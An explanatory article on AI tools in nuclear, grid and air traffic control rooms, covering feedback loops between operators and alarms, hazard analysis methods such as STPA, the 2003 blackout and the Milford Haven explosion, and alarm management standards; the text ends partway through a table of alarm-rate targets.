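# Human-AI teams in safety-critical control rooms: alarms, operator behaviour and feedback

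## How control rooms work and where feedback arises

A control room is where a small crew monitors and steers a large technical process, such as a nuclear reactor, a refinery, a national electricity grid or the air traffic over a region. The crew reads measurements and alarms from screens and acts through switches, software commands or spoken instructions. An alarm signals a fault, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response from an operator. An alert is any automated warning, including alarms and warnings from an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Engineers call a control room safety-critical when a wrong or late response can kill people or black out a region.

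Automation has done part of the work in control rooms for decades. Control rooms now also use AI, meaning here software that learns its behaviour from data, and someone has to decide whether the team of people and machines is safe enough. This is hard to judge because the members of the team change one another's behaviour. If alarms often sound needlessly, operators respond to them more slowly, and engineers who notice the slow responses change the alarm settings. Records of what operators did become training data for the next AI tool. After an accident, a regulator may rewrite the rules for everyone.

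### Three control rooms

In a US nuclear plant, licensed reactor operators work the controls. A senior operator supervises them and leads them through written procedures, and a shift manager is responsible for the whole plant. Other operators walk the site, reading local gauges and turning valves. Little happens during most of a shift. The job gets hard when something fails and the crew must work out the state of the reactor from its instruments, then keep the fuel cooled.

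A grid control centre oversees thousands of machines that belong to other companies. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, describes the central task at Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's transmission network, as balancing generation and consumption at every moment so that the frequency does not drift from 50 hertz. When forecasts of weather or demand are wrong, the operator activates control energy, a reserve that suppliers have offered at short notice. Colleagues watch for overloaded lines and decide which equipment may go out of service for repair.

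Air traffic controllers in an en route centre handle aircraft between airports. Each controller keeps the aircraft in one block of airspace a prescribed distance apart, often with a partner who plans ahead. A separate traffic management unit looks hours ahead and limits the flow into crowded areas. Unlike a reactor operator, who can control the process directly, a controller acts by giving pilots instructions, mostly over the radio.

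### The control loop, layer by layer

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) defines a nuclear plant's control loop as the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time, and includes the human operators in the loop. Bye, who works at the Halden research project on people and technology in nuclear plants, describes the loop from its innermost part outward.

The innermost layer is an automatic controller. Take a tank whose water level must stay constant. A sensor measures the level, the controller subtracts it from the desired level to get an error *e*, and it sets a valve according to a sum of three terms:

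*u* = *K*ₚ·*e* + *K*ᵢ·∫*e* d*t* + *K*_d·d*e*/d*t*

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Once engineers have tuned the three constants, the controller holds the level without anyone's attention. Bye mentions a tank in the chemical industry for which this classic design was inadequate, but a machine-learning agent worked perfectly once engineers had trained it. Such an agent might be acceptable in a nuclear plant if designers gave it few inputs and outputs, so that engineers could test it for its intended use, and had other equipment ready to limit the damage if it failed.

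The second layer is the safety shutdown system, which works independently of the ordinary controller. When a measurement crosses a limit, it brings the process to a safe state, which in a reactor means inserting the control rods. Designers rely on diversity (different equipment for the same job, so that one flaw cannot disable both), analogue backups and formal methods, which prove mathematically that the logic meets its specification. The nuclear industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital electronics in this layer, and Bye judges the layer unready for AI. In power grids, the equivalent is the relays that disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second. In airliners, it is TCAS, an on-board system that issues a "climb" or "descend" instruction directly to the pilots when another aircraft comes too close.

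The crew is the third layer and deals with whatever the first two were not built for. Operators often recognise the state of a plant from the pattern of its alarms instead of working through them one at a time. This works badly in an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than anyone can handle them.

An AI aid makes a fourth layer. It can sit on the way in, between the instruments and the crew, or on the way out, between the crew and the process. It can also bypass the crew. Bye's scheme follows the stages of the operator's own work, from detection to action, and an AI can take a job at any of them:

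- It can filter alarms, which means grouping them, ranking them or hiding those that add nothing.
- It can diagnose, either by suggesting several possible causes for the crew to explore or by naming one.
- It can recommend an action and leave the crew to take it, as GridOptions, a decision-support tool at the Dutch grid operator TenneT, does.
- It can run a procedure, checking the condition at each written step and perhaps carrying the step out.
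- It can act on the process by itself, with an operator supervising.

Filtering mistakes are among the hardest to catch, even though filtering looks like the mildest of these jobs. An operator can reject a bad recommendation but cannot easily notice an alarm that never appeared. The type of AI also matters. Engineers can validate that many machine-learning models give the same output for the same input, much as they can with other software. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, sometimes produce false information. Bye observes that an AI engineer may be content with correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. A language model can therefore advise operators, but the safety claim must not depend on it.

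Engineers in these industries use much of their AI outside the control loop, in offices, to search documents, plan maintenance or review past events. They have time to check an answer before it affects the plant, and regulators require less of these systems. Office use can still affect the control room, though. A maintenance error can leave a hidden fault that appears only when operators need the equipment. A search tool for past events becomes part of the control loop once someone connects it to a control room screen and operators start taking its advice. Bye would then hold it to the requirements for any other advisory system inside the loop.

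### What operators use in late 2026

US nuclear plants use language models widely for office work but, on public evidence, not at the controls. In August 2026 the company Atomic Canyon made its assistant NIVA available to the whole US fleet. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), NIVA answers plain-language questions from regulatory and technical documents and searches records of past operating events by meaning. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) relays a report by the magazine IEEE Spectrum that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had the chance to adopt AI during the year and most did. The same report stresses that NIVA and its main rival are under human oversight and kept well away from plant operations.

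That boundary may not last long. Atomic Canyon planned to pilot a troubleshooting assistant before the end of 2026, which would be closer to the crew's own work than a library search is. Researchers are also working on control itself. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports the first US experiment in which engineers adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time. *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes a partnership with the US Department of Energy whose aims include automating reactor control with AI.

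Swissgrid's AI tool, the Optimizer, predicts how much control energy the network will soon need, picks the cheapest offers and activates them without operator intervention. It began as a decision aid and went into live operation as an autopilot between January and May 2025. The AI therefore already acts inside the real-time loop, though only on one narrow task. Operators oversee it and regularly check the results.

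The California ISO (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, uses AI to review outage requests ahead of real-time operation. Every day it receives more than 500 new requests to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission equipment, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that a set of AI agents now analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, and that human reviewers keep the final authority. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the agents with CAISO, and the reported results cover the agents' speed but not how often they miss a dangerous combination of outages. Approved outages determine which lines the real-time operator will have the next day, so this planning tool also affects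 the control loop.

Most other grid tools advise or are still in development. EPRI (2026), the US power industry's research institute, is offering aLLarMa for testing. The tool sorts and prioritises grid alarms and answers questions about them in plain English. GridCompanion, an assistant from a German Fraunhofer institute, helps control-room staff with analysis and does not intervene in operations (VDE, 2026). Britain's grid operator, NESO, is still designing the AI dispatch support set out in *The Volta programme*. PJM, the largest US grid operator, uses AI to review applications for grid connection. Its strategy chief, Khan (2026), writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that AI could play a major role in areas such as outage planning, forecasting and operator training, but that PJM is not talking about autonomous operation of the grid. Poor record-keeping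 is one obstacle to wider use. An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bought SMART, a new air traffic control system, as part of an $875 million programme. SMART predicts congestion and, according to the US Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), coordinates schedules and routes before aircraft depart. The FAA switched it on over Washington on 21 September 2026. By mid-November it had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving about ten minutes each, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). That is three or four flights a day, too few to draw conclusions about safety. The FAA has nonetheless extended SMART to all 22 en route centres, despite concerns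 in Congress about testing and oversight, which Ryan records in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026). SMART does not keep aircraft apart, and the president of the controllers' union said in AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* that humans will do that.

### Feedback and interdependence

A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and either amplifies or counteracts the original change. Balancing a grid is an example of counteracting feedback. When consumption exceeds generation, the frequency falls, the operator activates control energy, and the frequency recovers. A late response to an alarm can start amplifying feedback. The disturbance spreads and sets off more alarms, each leaves the operator less time for the next, and the responses come even later.

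Counteracting feedback is often safe, but it can also cancel an improvement. If engineers make an alert more sensitive so that it catches more faults, it also gives more false alarms. Operators then respond to it more slowly, and part of the gain is lost. Delay can also cause problems, because an operator who sees no effect from the first batch of control energy may call for a second and end up with too much.

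Team members are interdependent when each needs something from the others to do their own part. When a nuclear crew works through an emergency procedure, the supervisor reads out a step, and a reactor operator checks the instrument and reports the value. The operator needs the step to know which value to check, and the supervisor needs that value to choose the next step. If an AI takes over reading the procedure, it still needs correct values, and the operator needs to know which step it has reached and why.

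### Four loops, from seconds to years

The fastest feedback loop takes seconds or minutes. An alarm sounds, the operator acts, the process changes, and the alarm clears or another one sounds. Crews train for this loop in simulators, and it is the easiest to study because an observer can watch it repeat many times in a day. An AI aid changes what the operator sees during the loop, or how soon they see it.

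Over weeks, an alerting system's error rate affects how much operators trust it, and therefore how they respond. Researchers distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alert sounds, from reliance, the tendency to assume that all is well while the system is silent. False alerts mainly reduce compliance, and missed events reduce reliance. Engineers complete the feedback loop when they adjust the settings based on how operators responded, which changes the error rate again. However, trust need not follow performance. Bye points out that people can trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right.

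Swissgrid went through this loop with its Optimizer. Operators who had activated control energy for decades doubted that a machine would do it better, and they hardly used the first version, partly because it took so much time. Managers then brought interns into the control centre to help with it, and Steiner reports that usage rose until the automatic version arrived. Usage figures from those months are weak evidence of whether the operators had come to trust the tool.

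The third loop acts through operators' skill and takes months to years. When automation takes over a task, operators practise it less and their skill fades, which gives the organisation another reason to leave the task to the machine. This feedback is amplifying, but so slow that the change in any one month is unlikely to cause alarm. Bye raises it as a set of open questions, including whether people who have only ever monitored will be able to step in. Swissgrid's operators now check activations that they used to make, so their experience could help answer these questions.

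Data can take the same slow route. CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes its outage assistant, then a prototype, as learning from historical data and operating procedures, that is, from what people did before the assistant existed. Once reviewers work with its advice every day, their decisions will depend partly on it, so a later version that learned from those decisions would partly be learning from its predecessor. Khuhro reports that the developers on the same panel choose not to retrain models continuously on live grid data, which removes the fast version of this loop but leaves the slow one wherever daily use guides the next release.

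The last feedback loop, in which accidents lead to new rules and the rules change designs, takes years. After the reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to put a technical adviser on each shift, review the layout of their control rooms and install a display of the main safety measurements. The same process is still under way after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to HR 7613* (2026), a bill text from March 2026, has sections on helicopter routes around the airport and on a task force to improve the alert that warns controllers of converging aircraft. If that alert becomes more sensitive, controllers will probably hear more false warnings, which would change how much they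 trust the alert and how they respond to it.

Because of these loops, a part that is safe alone can be unsafe in use. Engineers test a part against a set of inputs and accept it if its outputs are good enough. This is reasonable for the confined tank controller, because using the controller does not change how the tank responds to it. An alarm filter or a diagnostic adviser sends its output to people, who change their habits in response, so after some months the part is working under conditions that nobody tested. It is an open question whether existing methods for estimating human error can account for this. Two sound parts can also fail together without any gradual change in habits. Over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002, a controller noticed late that an airliner and a cargo aircraft were converging, and instructed the airliner to descend. Moments later TCAS instructed the airliner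 to climb and the cargo aircraft to descend. The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller's solution or both had followed TCAS. The airliner's crew obeyed the controller, the cargo crew obeyed TCAS, and 71 people died. The controller had no display that showed what TCAS had instructed.

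## Mapping who controls what and finding unsafe interactions

Engineers can look for gaps like the missing display in the Überlingen accident before anything goes wrong. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst draws a diagram, called a control structure, that shows who or what controls what, through which actions and with what feedback. The analyst then searches the diagram for control actions that would be unsafe.

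Most older methods treat an accident as a chain of events. Leveson (2004), whose theory of accidents underlies STPA, accepts that this works well when physical parts fail. It works less well for a teaching example in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024). A spacecraft's legs vibrated as they unfolded for landing, and the computer received a signal that it had touched down. The computer switched off the thrusters in mid-air and the lander crashed. No part had broken, but the software was working from a false picture of where the spacecraft was. Engineers who use STPA call a controller's picture of what it controls a process model, or a mental model if the controller is a person. Much of their work is asking how that model could become wrong.

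### Working through an alarm filter

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. Suppose a refinery wants to install an AI that hides low-value alarms so operators can concentrate on the rest.

The analyst first lists the losses that the refinery's stakeholders refuse to accept, such as deaths, damage to the plant and lost production. The next list is of hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. Engineers at a nuclear plant, for example, cannot control the wind or the location of the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. One hazard at the refinery is that a pressure, temperature or level goes outside its safe limits. The analyst leaves "The AI hides an important alarm" off the list because it is only one possible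 cause, and an analyst who starts from causes will probably overlook others. The analyst then restates each hazard as a constraint, which in this case is that the plant must stay within its limits.

The second step is to draw the control structure. Controllers with more authority go higher in the diagram, with arrows pointing down for control actions and up for feedback. The table gives the same information for the refinery's five controllers. The process has no row because it controls nothing, but it would be at the bottom of the diagram.

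| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The company, including its engineering team | Sets rules, approves or forbids the filter | Safety documents, incident reports |
| Engineering team | The AI filter | Sets the threshold for hiding alarms, retrains the AI | Log of alarms and of operators' responses |
| Supervisor | The operator | Assigns tasks, orders the filter off | The operator's reports |
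| Operator | The process and the AI filter | Moves valves, shuts units down, switches the filter off | Measurements, and the alarms that the AI lets through |
| AI filter | The alarm display | Hides or shows an alarm | Alarm signals from the process |

Drawing the structure can expose a flaw before the formal search begins. Here the operator can switch off the filter but has no basis for deciding when to do it, because there is no feedback about what the filter is hiding or whether it is still working. An arrow in the diagram means only that a channel exists, not that messages always arrive or that people always obey them.

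In the third step the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could lead to a hazard. There are four ways, and for the action "hide an alarm" they might look like this:

- Not given: during an alarm flood, the AI leaves hundreds of repeated alarms on the screen and the operator misses the one that matters.
- Wrongly given: the AI hides a low-flow alarm when only one cooling pump is running and that pump is losing flow.
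- Mistimed: during a shutdown, the AI starts to hide a unit's alarms before operators have emptied the unit.
- Stopped too soon or applied too long: the AI goes on hiding those alarms after the unit has restarted.

Every entry must state its context, because hiding an alarm is often the right thing to do. The context must be the true state of the plant, even if the AI's data indicate something else. The analyst then does the same for the other controllers. For instance, an operator might leave a faulty filter on, or the engineering team might raise the threshold just before the refinery changes to a different crude oil.

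The fourth step is to write scenarios that explain why a controller would act unsafely, or why a correct action would have no effect. Most of the useful requirements come from this step, since a requirement like "The AI must not hide important alarms" is true but too general for an engineer to implement.

The refinery normally runs two cooling pumps, and when the flow through one drops, the other makes up for it. Operators have therefore dismissed the low-flow alarm hundreds of times, and an AI that learned from their responses gives it a low score. When a maintenance crew takes the second pump out of service, the alarm becomes the only early sign of trouble, but the AI receives no maintenance data and still hides it. The analyst can conclude that the AI must receive the running state of the equipment and must show every alarm from equipment whose backup is out of service.

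In another scenario, the filter's software freezes. The alarm list stays short, as it does in normal operation, so the operator leaves the filter on. The refinery needs a separate device that checks the filter every few seconds and, if it gets no reply, warns the operator and returns all alarms to the screen. This fallback is a new control action that could start an alarm flood at a bad time, so the analyst must apply the third step to it too.

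The last scenario develops over months. Operators cannot respond to alarms that the AI hides, so the log records no response to them. The engineering team takes this as proof that the alarms had no value and raises the threshold, so the AI hides more. To break this amplifying loop, engineers must judge a hidden alarm by what the process did afterwards, not by the missing response. A control structure can reveal that such a loop exists, but estimating how quickly it would do harm requires a model that simulates the system over time.

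### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a disturbance in Ohio grew into a blackout that left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The official inquiry by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructs the afternoon almost minute by minute. The control room at the centre of the blackout belonged to FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. American Electric Power (AEP) ran the neighbouring grid to the south, and a regional coordinator called MISO watched over FirstEnergy and 36 other control areas.

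Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm. From then on, no alarms reached the operators' screens or the alarm log. Such a system can include an alarm for failure of the alarm software, but FirstEnergy's did not. The rest of the system kept collecting correct measurements, so the operators could have searched the displays by hand if they had known of the failure. They did not know, and they took the silence to mean that the grid was normal. (Relying on silence is a general problem with alerting systems, and alarm thresholds affect it.) Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, and each time the remaining lines had to carry more power.

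The information could still have reached the operators by other routes, including through FirstEnergy's own computer staff. When the server that hosted the alarm software failed at 14:41, the system moved the stalled program to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the computer staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08, saw that every process was running and believed they had solved the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. The staff had not told the operators about the failure and did not ask them whether alarms were coming in again.

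FirstEnergy's operators could also learn of faults by telephone. At 14:32 AEP called to say that a line shared by the two companies had tripped and reconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no sign of it. AEP called again at 15:19, after equipment on site had confirmed the trip, and the operator replied that there were no alarms and so no visible problem. A minute later, because FirstEnergy had no alarms, AEP decided to treat correct data from its own equipment as a "fluke".

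MISO should have been an independent check, but its main analysis tool, the state estimator, was not working either. A state estimator is a program that calculates the condition of the whole network from scattered measurements. Around midday an analyst switched off its automatic five-minute cycle to fix a fault. The analyst fixed the fault but forgot to switch the cycle back on before going to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but by then the program could not reach a solution because its model included a line that was no longer in service. MISO had its tools fully back at 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread uncontrollably.

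At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator finally told the computer staff that the system had "something seriously sick". Even if the operators had understood the problem sooner, no specific procedure required FirstEnergy to warn MISO when it lost a critical control-centre function, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

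The operators could have disconnected some customers to relieve the lines, and in STPA's terms, not doing so was the unsafe control action. In the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, an adviser at the federal energy regulator said that cutting 1,500 megawatts in northern Ohio would have kept the problem local. The Task Force is more cautious about timing. Its modelling indicates that disconnecting customers early enough would have saved the next critical line, but perhaps not the third line that hit a tree, because the tree was already touching it. The Task Force also blames poor tree trimming and inadequate studies of the grid's voltage, which working alarms would not have fixed.

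STPA has a counterpart for accidents that have already happened, called CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). Analysts using CAST assume that people's actions seemed reasonable to them at the time, and ask why. FirstEnergy's operators normally learned of a lost line from an alarm, but none had come. People who phoned the control room gave scattered and sometimes mistaken details, such as a tree-trimming crew that reported a fault on the wrong line. Operators also kept separate handwritten logs and had no wall map of the grid, so nobody pieced the information together. Telling operators to take phone calls more seriously would be a much weaker remedy than alerting them when the alarm software stops.

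### The Idaho study

*Optimizing Information Automation Using a New Method Based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Joe, Hettinger and colleagues, 2023) applied both methods to nuclear plants at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The long-term aim is an automated system that gives plant staff the right information for each job.

Researchers used CAST to analyse an incident in which an emergency diesel generator, the backup supply for safety equipment, started unintentionally. The plant had planned electrical work for a reactor shutdown but, before engineers had finished the design, rescheduled it for a time when the reactor was running. One electrical cubicle, unlike the others, held a drawer whose circuits could start the diesel. This would hardly have mattered during a shutdown, with the power off, but nobody repeated the original inspection after the change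 of plan. A planner, an independent reviewer and a senior operator all missed the danger, as did the people at several review meetings. A contract crew then saw a sign forbidding them to open the drawer. They found the cubicle's number, 318, on their list of isolated equipment and concluded that the cubicle was safe, but the number on the list referred to a fuse in a different cubicle. They opened the drawer, the diesel started and the reactor shut down.

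Joe and colleagues attribute the incident to time pressure and poor coordination, with each decision-maker apparently assuming that someone else would take charge. If so, another review meeting would probably not have helped. The plant lacked feedback to tell the people who had inspected the site, on the assumption that the power would be off, that the work had been rescheduled.

The STPA was a separate exercise covering a generic preventive maintenance system, made up of the managers, supervisors, plant workers and contractors who plan and do the work in a typical plant. The team derived six system-level constraints from ten losses and seven hazards. It then listed 25 control actions that could be ineffective and turned them into 27 design requirements for the information system. For example, a supervisor might authorise an out-of-date procedure, so the system must supply the current one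 and update itself whenever a procedure changes. The team left most of the search for unsafe control actions to later work.

One of the most useful findings was visible in the diagram itself, which had no formal communication link between the plant's own maintenance workers and the contractors, or between their immediate supervisors. This fits the diesel incident, where the team believes regular staff would probably have spoken to a supervisor before opening the drawer. But the same people carried out both analyses, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two independent teams.

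Under many of the requirements, the information system must verify something, such as whether a supervisor's schedule is correct. The system would sometimes be wrong, and supervisors who had it would probably check their schedules less carefully. A designer who adopts these requirements should therefore add the system to the diagram as a new controller and repeat the analysis.

### What AcciMap and FRAM add

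The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen introduced AcciMap in the 1990s. It arranges the causes of an event on levels, from government at the top to physical events at the bottom, and joins them with arrows. *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems* (Andersson, 2010) includes an AcciMap of why turbine operators in nuclear plants can lose track of what the automation is doing. It traces the problem to factors on four organisational levels.

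An AcciMap of the 2003 blackout would put tree contact with the power lines near the bottom. Above that would be FirstEnergy's five-year cycle for clearing vegetation, which was normal in the industry, and higher still would be NERC's lack of a vegetation standard and of authority to enforce the standards it did have. An STPA diagram can also include NERC, but its arrows show channels of control and feedback, while an AcciMap's arrows show what contributed to what in this particular case, including an industry habit that nobody had ordered. An AcciMap is therefore good for showing where a remedy belongs. The Task Force put mandatory reliability rules at the top of its 46 recommendations, and that remedy belongs well above the level of any control room. An AcciMap helps much less with accidents that have not happened yet, because it has no equivalent of STPA's four questions about each control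 action.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, starts from the work instead of the controllers. The analyst lists the activities in a job and describes each by six aspects: its input, its output, what must be true before it can start, the resources it uses, its timing, and what controls it. The analyst then examines how each activity varies on ordinary days and how several small variations could combine into a large one, which Hollnagel calls resonance.

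FRAM suits the MISO case because the events that afternoon were ordinary. Switching off an automatic cycle to find a fault and going to lunch are both sensible, and lines often go out of service. An STPA could list "the analyst does not restart the cycle" as an unsafe control action, but would not naturally show how a normal working day produces it, or why it coincided with another problem. For the refinery's alarm filter, a FRAM analyst would look at how engineers review hidden alarms in practice. Engineers probably fall behind on this review in busy weeks, when the plant is also more likely to be in an unusual state. FRAM depends on knowing how people actually work, and it has no obvious stopping point because almost any activity can vary in many ways.

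### How far to trust the results

Critics object that an STPA depends on who does it. The Idaho study supports this, since its STPA relied heavily on one author's experience of nuclear plants, and the team left validation with other experts to later work. Leveson and Thomas reply that the method limits this dependence. They describe the four types of unsafe control action as provably complete, and argue that mistakes about who controls whom rarely change the results. An analyst who treats the refinery's AI as a source of feedback instead of a controller will miss its unsafe actions in the third step, but should find the same hidden alarm in the fourth, which covers missing feedback. The fourth step is also the least structured. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal pattern for it, both to help newcomers who get stuck and to help reviewers find gaps.

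These replies hold only for what is in the diagram. The four types cover every way a listed action can be unsafe, but the analyst must still decide which actions, people and circumstances to list. An analyst who studied FirstEnergy before the blackout would have found the missing link between computer staff and operators only by treating the computer staff as part of the control room's safety. Leveson warns that any accident model can filter what investigators consider. STPA focuses on control and feedback, and the *STPA Handbook* acknowledges that a control structure does not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how a fire spreads between components. Asking operators, maintenance workers and computer staff to correct the diagram is an easy precaution.

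It is harder to say whether STPA finds more than other methods. According to slides published by INCOSE, the systems engineers' professional society, STPA finds scenarios that are unsafe even though nothing is unreliable, like the lander's, while older techniques find those that involve failures. This describes what each method is designed to find and is not a measurement. Joe and colleagues name better criteria, such as the number of insights that standard techniques would have missed and the time and training an analysis takes, but do not report a count comparing the methods. In a fair test, several teams would analyse the same plant using different methods, and researchers would later compare the teams' lists of unsafe scenarios with the incidents that occurred.

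The other common objection is that STPA produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas say this is deliberate. STPA is a worst-case method, so an unsafe action stays on the list even if a safeguard would probably catch it. They argue that nobody can know the likelihood of a hazard before the detailed design exists, or even afterwards if the system depends heavily on software. Aviation engineers sometimes write requirements such as fewer than five total losses of wheel braking per ten million flights, which made sense when brakes were hardware with known failure rates. Leveson and Thomas also report that project teams often dismissed plausible scenarios as extremely unlikely.

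This is a good argument against invented numbers, but refinery staff with a hundred scenarios still have to decide which to deal with first. The *STPA Handbook* suggests ranking them by the losses they lead to. That would not have helped much in the Idaho study, because all 25 ineffective control actions trace to the same three hazards, among them unsafe conditions for staff and unplanned loss of generation. Whoever approves a system will therefore usually also want an estimate of accident probabilities, at least for the parts with a failure record, and can use the STPA scenarios to check what the estimate leaves out.

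## Choosing alarms and keeping their number manageable

FirstEnergy's operators received no alarms in 2003 when they needed them. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, alarms arrived faster than operators could read them. Engineers have since agreed on standards for deciding which alarms a control room needs, how each should behave and how many an operator can handle.

### The Milford Haven explosion

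The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the accident and summarises it in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. An electrical storm that Sunday morning disturbed several units, and lightning started a fire. Staff shut down most of the affected plant but tried to keep running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. HSE concluded that they should have shut it down too.

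An outlet valve on one vessel was closed, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into the vessel. Once it was full, they could leave only through the pressure relief system, which leads to the flare where a refinery burns off waste gas. The flare system could not handle so much liquid. A pipe broke, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, and the cloud exploded about five hours after the storm. The operators' screens gave no overview of the process, where they might have noticed that liquid was going in but not coming out.

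In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms. Per operator and per ten minutes, that is

275 ÷ 2 × 10/11 = 125 alarms,

or one every 4.8 seconds. The usual threshold for an alarm flood is ten. HSE lists the excessive number of alarms as one failure among several, with poor maintenance and a plant modification that nobody had assessed for its consequences. Fewer alarms would not have opened the valve, but they would have given the operators more time to work out that it was shut. HSE's later research found similar alarm problems across industry, and found them preventable, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

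### Deciding what deserves an alarm

Process plants mostly follow three documents on alarm management. ISA-18.2 is a US standard from the International Society of Automation, IEC 62682 is its international counterpart, and EEMUA 191 is a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. EEMUA first published the guide in 1999 and its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024. All three treat alarm management as a lifecycle, a series of steps that engineers repeat for as long as the plant runs.

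The first step is to write an alarm philosophy, a document that defines what counts as an alarm at the site, how to assign priorities, and who may change a setting. Plants without one tend to have inconsistent alarm names and priorities, and several equally urgent alarms for a single fault, as IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) describes.

A team of operators and engineers then reviews every proposed alarm, a step called rationalisation. HSE expects each alarm to have a defined response and to leave the operator enough time to carry it out. A message that the operator would only note belongs in a log or on another display. EEMUA has separate categories for such messages, including one it calls "alerts", a narrower use of the word than usual. Many alarms would fail this test. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues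 cite a 1983 finding that only 7% of alarms led an operator to act.

The set point, the value at which an alarm sounds, must leave the operator enough time to respond. Suppose the level in a tank can rise by 2% of the tank's height per minute, and an automatic trip stops the inflow at 95%. The operator needs ten minutes to find the cause and have a colleague close a valve by hand, so the alarm must sound at 95 − 2 × 10 = 75% or lower. If the level often reaches 78% in normal operation, an alarm set that low will often sound needlessly, and raising the set point enough to prevent this would leave the operator too little time. The team could instead install a valve that the operator can close from the control room, or automate the response. Choosing the set point by a rule of thumb would hide this conflict. ABB's *Intelligent Alarm Management directs operators to critical events* notes that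 engineers typically set alarms at 80% and 20% of the operating range, but an alarm at 80% would give this operator only seven and a half minutes.

Priority tells the operator which of several alarms to deal with first. The team usually sets it by how bad the consequences of doing nothing would be and how little time there is to prevent them. The usual split is about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high priority. VanCamp, in *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, warns against judging consequences by imagining that the operator fails, then the protective system fails, and then someone makes another mistake. On that reasoning, almost any alarm can end in disaster, and if most alarms are rated critical, the rating doesn't help the operator decide which to handle first.

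### Stopping needless repeats

When the tank's level is close to 75%, ripples on the surface can set off the alarm again and again. Engineers call this chattering, and commonly apply the term to any alarm that sounds three or more times in a minute. One remedy is a deadband, also called hysteresis, which makes the alarm clear at a different value from the one that set it off. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests AI agents on a simulated chemical process with 22 alarms, gives the rule for a high alarm with threshold *L* and deadband *h*: the alarm becomes active when the measurement reaches *L* and clears only when the measurement falls below *L* − *h*. With a deadband of 2%, the tank alarm would sound at 75% and stay active until the level fell below 73%. If the deadband is too wide, the alarm may never clear.

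Delays are another remedy. An on-delay makes the alarm wait until the condition has lasted for a set time, so a brief spike does not set it off. An off-delay keeps the alarm active for a while after the condition has passed, so several crossings of the set point in a row count as one alarm. An on-delay leaves the operator less time to respond. In the tank, the level rises 1% during a 30-second delay, so the set point would have to drop to 74% to give the operator the same response time.

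Sometimes an alarm works correctly but is temporarily useless. An operator can shelve it, which hides it for a limited time, for example until a technician has replaced a faulty sensor. Engineers can also add state-based suppression, which hides alarms that are normal in a particular state of the plant, such as a low-flow alarm when someone has deliberately switched off the pump. NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022) describes flood suppression, which temporarily removes the expected alarms after a whole unit shuts down. All this takes a lot of work because someone has to establish which alarms are normal in each state, and the control system must identify the state correctly.

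A careless change to any of these settings can make an alarm useless, so the standards require management of change, in which a competent person reviews and records each alteration. Engineers must also keep measuring the alarm system, because even a well-designed one can deteriorate as sensors age and the process changes. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) distinguishes monitoring, which collects the numbers; assessment, which compares them with the site's goals; and audit, which also examines whether people follow the procedures.

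### The targets and the evidence for them

The IChemE Safety Centre, part of a professional body for chemical engineers, compiled these targets from the ISA, IEC and EEMUA documents for large plants with a central control room.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
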